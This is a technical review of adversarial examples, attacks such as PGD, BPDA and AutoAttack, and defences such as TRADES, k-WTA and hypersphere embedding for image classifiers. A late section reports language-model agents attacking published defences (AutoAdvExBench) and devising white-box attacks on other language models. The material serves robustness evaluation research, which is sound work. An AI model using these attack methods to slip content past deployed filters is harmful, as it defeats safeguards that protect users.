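# Architectural and pruning approaches to adversarial robustness in neural networks

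## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph that a neural network classifies correctly. An attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the network then puts the picture in another class, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class. They found such changes for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They also found that the changes transfer, meaning that a sizeable share of the images that fooled one network also fooled others with a different number of layers or entirely different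 training images.

There are two common reasons to care about adversarial robustness. One is security, since someone may benefit from getting a malicious file or a banned picture past a filter. The other is that attacks are a good way to test a system. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion cases, whereas someone searching for the failure may well find it.

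Most research on defences uses a few public image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (the same format with a hundred classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Researchers report a defended network's clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, which is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. Robust accuracy means little unless researchers also state the attack and the permitted size of the change.

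### What the attacker may do

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, whereas a black-box attacker has to query the network and use its replies, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and rely on them to fool the target too. Research on defences mostly assumes a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

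The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker can change an image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each number in the image. The standard ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour channel of every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values scaled to the range 0 to 1.

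These budgets are a convention. Real attackers can rotate a picture, crop it or put a sticker on the object, and Carlini and colleagues call the ℓp threat model "highly limited". They argue that it is still worth using because it is precise enough to test, and because a network that fails under tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic changes too.

### Why small changes add up

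The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each input then adds ε times the absolute value of its weight, and the score shifts by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

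A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. If every weight of a linear classifier has size 0.01 and an attacker moves each input by ε = 8/255 in the worst direction, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96, although each input contributes only about 0.0003. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can shift the same score by about 0.28, so the ℓ2 budget is weaker on this classifier.

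*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) set out this argument and proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. The paper used this idea to derive the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs little computation. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss (the number that training reduces) with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way.

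The linear account is at best a partial explanation of deep networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the account requires an image and its adversarial version to lie on the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie on different pieces, with markedly more boundaries between pieces along the FGSM direction than along a random direction. The idea that many small shifts add up still helps explain why high-dimensional inputs are vulnerable.

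### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

If the loss bends on the way, one large step is a crude way to climb it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts from a random point inside the budget around the original image x and repeats the update

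xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

L is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. Each step computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit, and in practice also keeps pixels within the valid brightness range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2 brightness levels each, with ε set to 8 levels, and used 20 steps in their hardest test.

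Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of changes the budget allows and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever images the attack has produced. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to run afresh for every batch, and this makes the method expensive, typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

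PGD is not guaranteed to come near the true inner maximum, because the loss is a complicated function with many separate peaks. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images, they found peaks that were far apart but very similar in height. They conjectured from this that a network able to withstand PGD would also withstand other attacks that use only gradients. The strength of the attack used in training also mattered a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained this way fitted the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

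Their own CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy. The method therefore gave the network real robustness but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

### TRADES

The loss of clean accuracy raised the question of whether one could choose how much to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, begin by splitting robust error into the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of images the network misclassifies without any change. Boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but that lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change can move them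 across it.

Reducing natural error can increase robust error. In a toy example, the line from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly makes no natural errors, but every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but an attacker can't change its answer, so its robust error is only 50%.

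Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the network's output on the clean image and its output on the worst nearby image x′, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. It never uses the label, so unlabelled images can feed it as well. The weight 1/λ (later papers often write β) sets the exchange rate. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a small residual network, at ε = 0.031, which is roughly 8/255:

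| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1.0 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5.0 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight in TRADES brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by about three points and raises robust accuracy by fifteen, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by five points and raises robust accuracy by six. On MNIST, the same range of weights barely changed clean accuracy, probably because the task is easy. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% robust accuracy for the Mądry network under the same attack. Most later papers use TRADES and PGD adversarial training as baselines for their own designs.

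### Gradient masking

PGD can fail either because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or because many exist but the gradient does not lead to them. In the second case, the defence masks its gradients, and the measured robust accuracy overstates the model's robustness.

A preprocessing step that rounds pixel values has zero gradient almost everywhere, so PGD never moves from its starting point, but a change large enough to push some pixels over a rounding threshold still reaches the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls such gradients shattered and describes two other ways a design can spoil the gradient. Very deep or repeated computation can make it vanish or explode, and random numbers drawn at prediction time can make it noisy. Attackers counter this noise by averaging over many draws, a method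 called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a way to attack defenses that shatter gradients. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network, and a backward pass, which carries derivatives from the loss back to the pixels. BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces the layer that shatters the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For rounding or denoising, whose output is close to its input, the attacker can use the identity function, which treats the operation as having slope one. The gradient is then slightly wrong at each iteration of the attack but good enough over many. Using the substitute on the forward pass as well works much worse, or not at all.

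Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. PGD adversarial training was one of the two that did not, and its robustness claims held up.

Masking leaves traces that a careful evaluator can look for:

- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. The white-box attacker knows strictly more and can always ignore the extra knowledge, so doing worse means that the gradients mislead.
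- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. With a large enough budget one can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so success should reach 100%.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- A single-step attack beats an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- Random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.

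A defence can pass all of these checks and still mask gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation practice, cites work from 2025 in which even TRADES, a well-established method, masked gradients at some settings of batch size, learning rate and β.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Much of the early confusion came from researchers testing their own defences with attacks they had tuned themselves or had not tuned at all. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers. When a network is almost certain of the right class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the logits (the raw class scores) by a large constant has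 this effect without changing any of the network's decisions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the user nothing to tune:

1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget, checks its progress at set points, and when progress stalls it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far.
2. APGD on a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this loss takes the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Rescaling the logits cancels out. The attack tries nine target classes in turn.
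3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, where the other three search within a fixed budget.
4. Square Attack, a black-box random search that changes the image, reads the scores and keeps what helps. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Results can vary widely between attacks. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. Across 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, where the gap was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models and thirty points for eight. Accuracy fell much less for the better adversarially trained models, from 47.04% to 44.04% for the Mądry network and from 56.43% to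 53.08% for TRADES.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack at fixed perturbation budgets. These are 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. Each entry lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the architecture, the publication venue and whether training used extra data, which improves both accuracies. If another attack has lowered a model's robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did, the entry also lists that lower figure.

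The leaderboard accepts only networks whose gradients are not generally zero, that always give the same output for the same input, and that do not run an optimisation loop while predicting. The second rule excludes stochastic networks, so their published figures lack this common standard of comparison.

AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached, which is the first of the traces listed above. This rule came from the case of a network with k-winners-take-all activations, an early architectural defence. The original paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it to 7.4%.

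*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, 98 of them in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ category. Those 98 average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, where the most robust model reaches 75.28%. The paper also compares each model with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related architecture. The adversarially trained models' clean accuracy is 7.59 points lower on average, a difference that papers on defences rarely report.

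### Upper bounds and certificates

True robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. An attack tries only some of these changes, so it can miss one that would cause an error. Measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack only as a minimal test. A new defence may also happen to interfere with the specific methods used in a fixed attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined by designing an attack for each one, although nearly all of the original papers already included adaptive attacks.

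Certified robustness is a lower bound on a network's robustness. A verifier proves that no change within the budget can alter the network's answer on a given image, and the certified figure is the share of images with such a proof. This figure is occasionally close to the accuracy measured under attack. An MNIST network trained for certification, with ε = 0.3, kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and had a proven lower bound of 93.32%. More often the certified figure is far too low, especially for networks not trained for certification. A certificate also covers only the images that were checked, and the verifier can be faulty. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verifiers. A robustness figure that is not explicitly certified is safest read as an upper bound.

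### Why change the network as well

Adversarial training sets the network's objective, but how low the worst-case loss can go depends on what the network can represent. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that a straight line can separate. A robust classifier must also separate the small boxes around the points, which can take a much more crooked boundary. In their experiments, low-capacity networks that could learn the ordinary task well gave the same answer to every image after PGD training. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss.

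Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the near-linear units that make networks easy to train also make them easy to attack. Besides varying network size, researchers have since changed the activation functions, normalised the features and class weights in the final layer, trained several networks to vote together, and redesigned the blocks of residual networks and vision transformers. Others remove weights from a trained robust network, search for a robust subnetwork among untrained random weights, or flatten small variations in a network's features after training. Stochastic networks add randomness at prediction time.

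Architectural changes and pruning both alter the function that the attacker has to differentiate. Carlini and colleagues warn that any change to the architecture is likely to affect how well standard attacks perform, so a jump in robust accuracy after such a change may mean either that the new design has removed adversarial examples or that it has made them harder for PGD to find.

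## k-winners-take-all activations and the adaptive attack that defeated them

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) deliberately masked gradients, which many defences do by accident. They assumed that an accurate network will always have adversarial examples, so they tried to make them hard to find rather than eliminate them. They changed only the activation function, the nonlinear step that follows each layer's weighted sums. The new function makes the network's output jump when the input changes very slightly, so an attacker can no longer use the gradient to decide how to change the input.

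### How the activation works

The usual activation function, ReLU, treats each value in a layer separately, keeping it if it is positive and setting it to zero if it is negative. The k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA) makes the values compete. It keeps the k largest in the layer and sets all the others to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

Because layers differ in size, the designer fixes a ratio γ, and a layer with N values keeps the k = ⌊γN⌋ largest. At γ = 0.1, it keeps about one value in ten. Xiao and colleagues call γ the sparsity ratio, although it is the share kept. A convolutional layer selects the k largest values from all its channels and positions together. Finding them takes time proportional to N, as ReLU does, so replacing ReLU adds little computation.

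Suppose a layer produces the five values (3.00, 2.01, 2.00, 0.90, 0.30) and k is 2, so the activation keeps the two largest values and sets the rest to zero. The next layer multiplies the results by the weights (1, −3, 4, 1, −2) and adds them up, which gives 3.00 − 6.03 = −3.03. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value from 2.00 to 2.02, it overtakes the second value, which drops to zero, and the output becomes 3.00 + 8.08 = 11.08. ReLU would keep all five values in both cases, so the output would only move from 5.27 to 5.35.

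Nearly all of that change happens at the instant when the two values swap places. At that point they are equal, and if x* is their common value, the output jumps by

(Wⱼ − Wᵢ) · x*,

where Wᵢ is the weight of the value that drops out and Wⱼ the weight of the one that comes in. Here the jump is 7 × 2.01 = 14.07. Its size depends on how different the two weights are and on how large the k-th largest value is. A smaller k makes that value larger, so keeping fewer winners produces bigger jumps.

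Like a ReLU network, a k-WTA network is piecewise linear in its input. But its output, unlike a ReLU network's, can jump where one unit replaces another among the k largest.

### Why gradient attacks were expected to fail

Jumps would not trouble an attacker much if they were rare. Xiao and colleagues therefore proved a theorem about how close together they lie, for a single layer with random weights and no bias terms. Multiplying the whole input by a positive constant does not change which values win, so the theorem counts only the part of a change that is perpendicular to the input. Let m be the number of inputs and β the squared size of that part relative to the squared size of the input. If the layer's width is at least of the order of

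(m / γβ) · log(m / γβ),

then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ every change of that size or larger alters the set of winners. The wider the layer, the smaller the change that is enough. A PGD step therefore tends to land on a different linear piece from the one where the attacker computed the gradient.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the same jumps do not ruin training, even though training also follows gradients, in this case with respect to the weights. In a sufficiently wide layer, different training images have almost entirely different sets of winners, so one weight update changes the winners for only a few images and the total loss hardly jumps. Training was slow when γ was 0.2 or less. To reach γ = 0.1 in ordinary training, they started at 0.2 and lowered γ by 0.005 every two passes through the data.

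They also considered BPDA, an attack that replaces a non-smooth function with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. They knew of no smooth function close enough to k-WTA, and they expected the errors of any approximation to build up from layer to layer.

Their main CIFAR-10 tests used a ResNet-18 and the usual budget of about 8/255. They ran 40-step PGD, three other gradient attacks and a transfer attack, and reported the lowest accuracy that any of them reached:

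| Training | ReLU, clean | ReLU, attacked | k-WTA (γ = 0.1), clean | k-WTA (γ = 0.1), attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 49.8% | 76.6% | 55.0% |

With PGD adversarial training, k-WTA appeared to add seven points of robust accuracy while losing about five points of clean accuracy. On MNIST with ordinary training, the k-WTA network kept 62.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.3, while the ReLU network's accuracy fell to zero.

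Xiao and colleagues checked for gradient masking, one sign of which is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one. They trained a second copy of each network from a different random start, made adversarial examples on the copy and tried them on the original. The adversarially trained k-WTA network kept 67.2% accuracy under this black-box attack and 50.7% under white-box attack, so the test showed no sign of gradient masking.

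### How the attack was built

Tramèr and colleagues first noted that the only black-box attack in this evaluation was a transfer attack. Such attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same architecture can have very different internal representations. In their experience, the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Xiao and colleagues had not tried attacks that query the defended network and use its scores or final answers. Their gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Two of them minimised the ℓ2 size of the change although the budget was in ℓ∞, so they should have done much worse than proper ℓ∞ attacks. Yet the results were often only a few points apart.

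Next they ran PGD on the released networks with γ = 0.1, using 400 steps instead of 40. The cross-entropy loss swung up and down during the attack without steady progress, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

To see why, they moved an image in a random direction, changing it by at most 0.1%, and plotted how far the correct class's logit led the next highest. The lead stayed roughly constant, jumped abruptly to another level, then did the same again. The gradient gives only the slope of the plateau the image is on and misses the jumps at the edges, which account for most of the change in the loss over any useful distance.

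This suggested estimating the slope over a wider region. At each step, the final attack draws 20,000 random perturbations δ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 8/255, in pairs of δ and −δ. It measures the cross-entropy loss at these points around the current image, averages the results into one direction, and moves that way. After 100 steps, accuracy had fallen from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0%, the figure Tramèr and colleagues took as the original claim, to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

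A staircase shows why averaging helps. If every step is flat, the gradient is zero wherever it exists, although someone who keeps walking will certainly get higher. Averaging the height over a stretch that covers many steps turns the staircase into a ramp. For a loss L, the averaged version is L_σ(x) = E[L(x + δ)], and its gradient is

∇L_σ(x) = (1 / 2σ²) · E[ (L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)) · δ ].

The right-hand side uses only values of the loss, not derivatives, so it accounts for jumps in the loss. Tramèr and colleagues describe their attack as a black-box attack that estimates gradients from finite differences, but the formula they print averages the network's own gradients at the noisy points. The two are equivalent for a smooth loss. If the loss were a staircase with perfectly flat steps, the averaged gradients would be zero, so their description in words probably explains better why the attack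 worked.

The attack uses about two million noisy copies of each image, which takes too much computation to be practical as a routine test. This does not make the defence more robust, because robust accuracy depends on whether any permitted change fools the network, however much computation is needed to find it.

### Why the adversarial examples were still there

The theorem about dense jumps implies that a small change to the input will alter the set of winners, but not that the network will still give the right answer. Robustness requires the correct class to keep the highest logit for every perturbation within the budget, and nothing in k-WTA encourages this. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the jumps might even create adversarial examples by making the logits fluctuate sharply in regions where an ordinary network would have been confidently correct.

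The result for adversarial training is more damaging, because k-WTA took away the robustness that this training would otherwise have provided. In the original tests, the same architecture with ReLU and PGD training kept 43.6% accuracy under attack. That network was not tested against the smoothed attack, but PGD-trained ReLU networks have mostly held up well under later, stronger attacks. The k-WTA network kept almost no accuracy under the smoothed attack. This is likely because Xiao and colleagues trained it with 8-step PGD, which the jumps had disabled, so the network rarely saw the adversarial images it needed to become robust.

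The 7.4% that RobustBench lists for k-WTA does not contradict this, since it belongs to a different network, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, later asked whether automatic checks could have caught the problem. They looked at a k-WTA network on 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. A repeat of the original attack left 67% accuracy, and the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack left 35% and 28%. Their checks found several separate faults in the original attack:

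- On all ten images they sampled, the loss varied by more than 10% within a tiny distance of the image.
- On 23% of the images, PGD had passed through an adversarial example and then returned a later point that was not one. The PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries had this bug at the time.
- On 11% of the images, the attack was still improving when it stopped.

Accuracy fell to 9% after they averaged over 2,000 noisy copies, kept the best point found and ran more steps. Some of the warnings remained, so they expected a longer attack to lower accuracy further. They averaged over a tenth as many samples as Tramèr and colleagues, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

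### A general method for attacking a defence

k-WTA was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and they described their failed attempts along with the successful ones so that others could learn the procedure. It starts with reading the paper and the code for reasons why the original attacks might have missed something. The attacker then tries something close to plain gradient ascent, because a simple attack that fails is easier to diagnose than a complicated one. Each failure suggests a change to the loss or to the method of maximising it, and the cycle repeats.

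Most of their advice concerns the loss, which should be easy to maximise and consistent, so that a higher value always means a stronger attack. Several of the original evaluations used losses that could be fully maximised without defeating the defence.

*The Odds are Odd* proposes a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits shift in an unusual way, on the theory that adversarial examples are more sensitive to noise than ordinary images. The paper reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Its evaluation included an adaptive attack that combined PGD with averaging over the noise, but the detector can catch this attack because PGD drives the network to abnormally high confidence in the wrong class. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change have the opposite weakness, since they stop just past the decision boundary, where a little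 noise moves the image back across it.

Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that would give the attacked image the same logits as an ordinary image of another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the version of the detector with one noise source caught only 17% of the attacks. When they also averaged this new loss over the noise, as the original evaluation had done with an unsuitable loss, that detector caught none.

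Complicated defences often failed because of one weak part. One of the thirteen defences passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic but makes the gradients unstable on a computer. Removing that step broke the defence. Another combined three networks and four scores for each class. Its scores were so noisy that it misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images by chance, so trying a few thousand random perturbations per image reduced its MNIST accuracy to below 50%. The thirteen also included a training loss with fixed class centres and an ensemble trained for diversity.

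Nearly all of the thirteen papers included adaptive attacks, which was an improvement, as almost no defence papers did so in 2017 and about a third did in 2018. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to attack any of the thirteen defences, and they concluded that the field's problem was methodological.

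"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" defeated all thirteen defences it examined, but that result can't be used to estimate how many published defences fail. The paper selected defences from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and left out those that seemed likely to fail in the same way as another. It also says that some version of these ideas might still improve robustness. The result is nevertheless strong evidence that peer review and a section on adaptive attacks were not enough to make a robustness claim reliable.

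### Automating adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Yao, Bielik and colleagues soon automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They noticed that experts tend to combine the same building blocks: an attack algorithm with its settings, a loss, and changes to the network such as removing a layer or applying BPDA to it. Their program first tries the possible network changes and keeps the one that makes the network easiest to attack. It then builds a sequence of attacks, choosing each for its success on the images that the previous ones failed to break. On 10 of 24 defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better.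 Such a search can only recombine the blocks that people have given it, and Yao and colleagues thought that inventing a truly new attack could not be automated.

This search still leaves people to read a defence's code and work out what is wrong with it, which language models could in principle do. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do it. An agent, meaning a language model that can run code and act on the results, receives a defence's implementation and a set of images, and has to produce adversarial examples within a fixed budget. According to a March 2025 preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, the benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences, which the team found by filtering more than 600,000 papers and then trying to get the code to run. Another 24 come from a self-study course whose teachers had rewritten published defences to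 be easy to analyse. An attack succeeds if it brings the defence's accuracy below half its accuracy on clean images.

| Version | Agent | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| July 2025 | Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Messy software partly explains the gap between the two columns. In the March version, the agents had to get each defence running, make it differentiable, attack it with a single FGSM step and then extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this old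 version doesn't have.

Some failures were closer to the k-WTA problem, in that the agents did not find a way round gradients that gave no useful direction. Giving a model the published attack paper made little difference. So in early 2025 the models lacked the skill that had mattered most in breaking k-WTA, which was recognising a misleading gradient and building a better estimate. A success on the benchmark is also weaker evidence than a published break, because the team sometimes ran simplified versions of the defences or used suboptimal settings.

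The share of real defences broken by the best system rose from 21% to 37% between March and July 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. The public log of the benchmark's runs, Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 37% figure is a poor guide to what current agents could do. Work on a related problem suggests that they could do much more. *Claudini* (2026) used language-model agents to devise new white-box attacks on other language models. These attacks beat more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for a defence.

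## Hypersphere embedding with normalised features and class weights

Hypersphere embedding changes only the last layer of a network, and researchers use it with adversarial training rather than alone. It came from face recognition, where it helps a network group photographs of the same person and separate those of different people. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) added it to several forms of adversarial training. In most of the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, it raised robust accuracy under PGD by five to six points with almost no extra computation. Little of that gain remains under stronger attacks, probably because the new logits are so close together that they misdirect PGD.

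### From inner products to cosines

The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector z. For each class l, the last layer has a weight vector Wₗ and a constant bₗ, called the bias. It computes the logit

Wₗ · z + bₗ = ‖Wₗ‖ ‖z‖ cos θₗ + bₗ,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and θₗ is the angle between Wₗ and z. A class can get a high logit because its weight vector points in nearly the same direction as the features, or simply because its weight vector is long.

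Hypersphere embedding removes the lengths. It divides the feature vector and every weight vector by its own length and drops the bias, which leaves

(Wₗ / ‖Wₗ‖) · (z / ‖z‖) = cos θₗ.

All the vectors now lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the network predicts the class whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with the features.

Cosines make poor logits for training because they all lie between −1 and 1. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so a probability near 1 requires large differences between logits. With two classes whose cosines are 0.9 and 0.1, the first class gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69, even though the features point in nearly the same direction as its weight vector. With ten classes, the probability of the correct class could not exceed about 0.45, even if its cosine were 1 and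 every other cosine were −1.

The training loss therefore multiplies the cosines by a scale s. It also subtracts a margin m from the cosine of the correct class y:

L = −log [ exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ exp(s cos θₗ) ) ],

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues used s = 15 and m = 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Without the margin, this scale raises the probability in the two-class example from 0.69 to 0.999994. With the margin, the cosine of 0.9 counts as only 0.7, and the loss is about twenty times larger, although still tiny. The network has to push the correct class further ahead to bring the loss back down.

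Adversarial training uses the normalisation in both the attack and the weight update, and the trained network keeps it when making predictions. The margin applies only to the weight update, and in TRADES only to the term for the clean image. The paper's formulas also omit the scale from the attack, which maximises the cross-entropy computed directly from the cosines.

The scale s and the margin both need tuning. With TRADES and a margin of 0.2, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 50.33% at s = 1 to 62.02% at s = 15, then fell to 57.51% at s = 20. Clean accuracy fell from 89.34% to 84.88% and then 77.67% at the same three scales. At s = 15, raising the margin from 0 to 0.2 increased PGD accuracy by 1.7 points, but raising it further to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by about ten points and PGD accuracy by about six.

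### Why normalisation might help

Pang and colleagues expected normalised features to make attacks more efficient, which would reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. An attacker who follows the gradient of ‖z‖ cos θ changes both the length and the angle of the feature vector. The length multiplies every logit equally, so without a bias it can't change the predicted class. Normalising the features removes the length from the gradient, so each step changes only the angle.

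They tested this on an ordinarily trained network by normalising the features only in the attack's loss. Accuracy after one PGD step was 67.09% without normalisation and 62.89% with it, and after two steps it was 50.37% and 33.75% respectively. In adversarial training, three PGD steps with hypersphere embedding gave higher accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack than seven steps without it.

Normalising the features should also shift training towards hard examples. An ordinary network can keep lowering its loss on an image it already classifies correctly by making the feature vector longer. With normalised features, the loss depends on a cosine, which can't exceed 1, so easy images soon contribute little to the weight update. Hard examples, which in adversarial training are mostly the attacked images, then have more influence.

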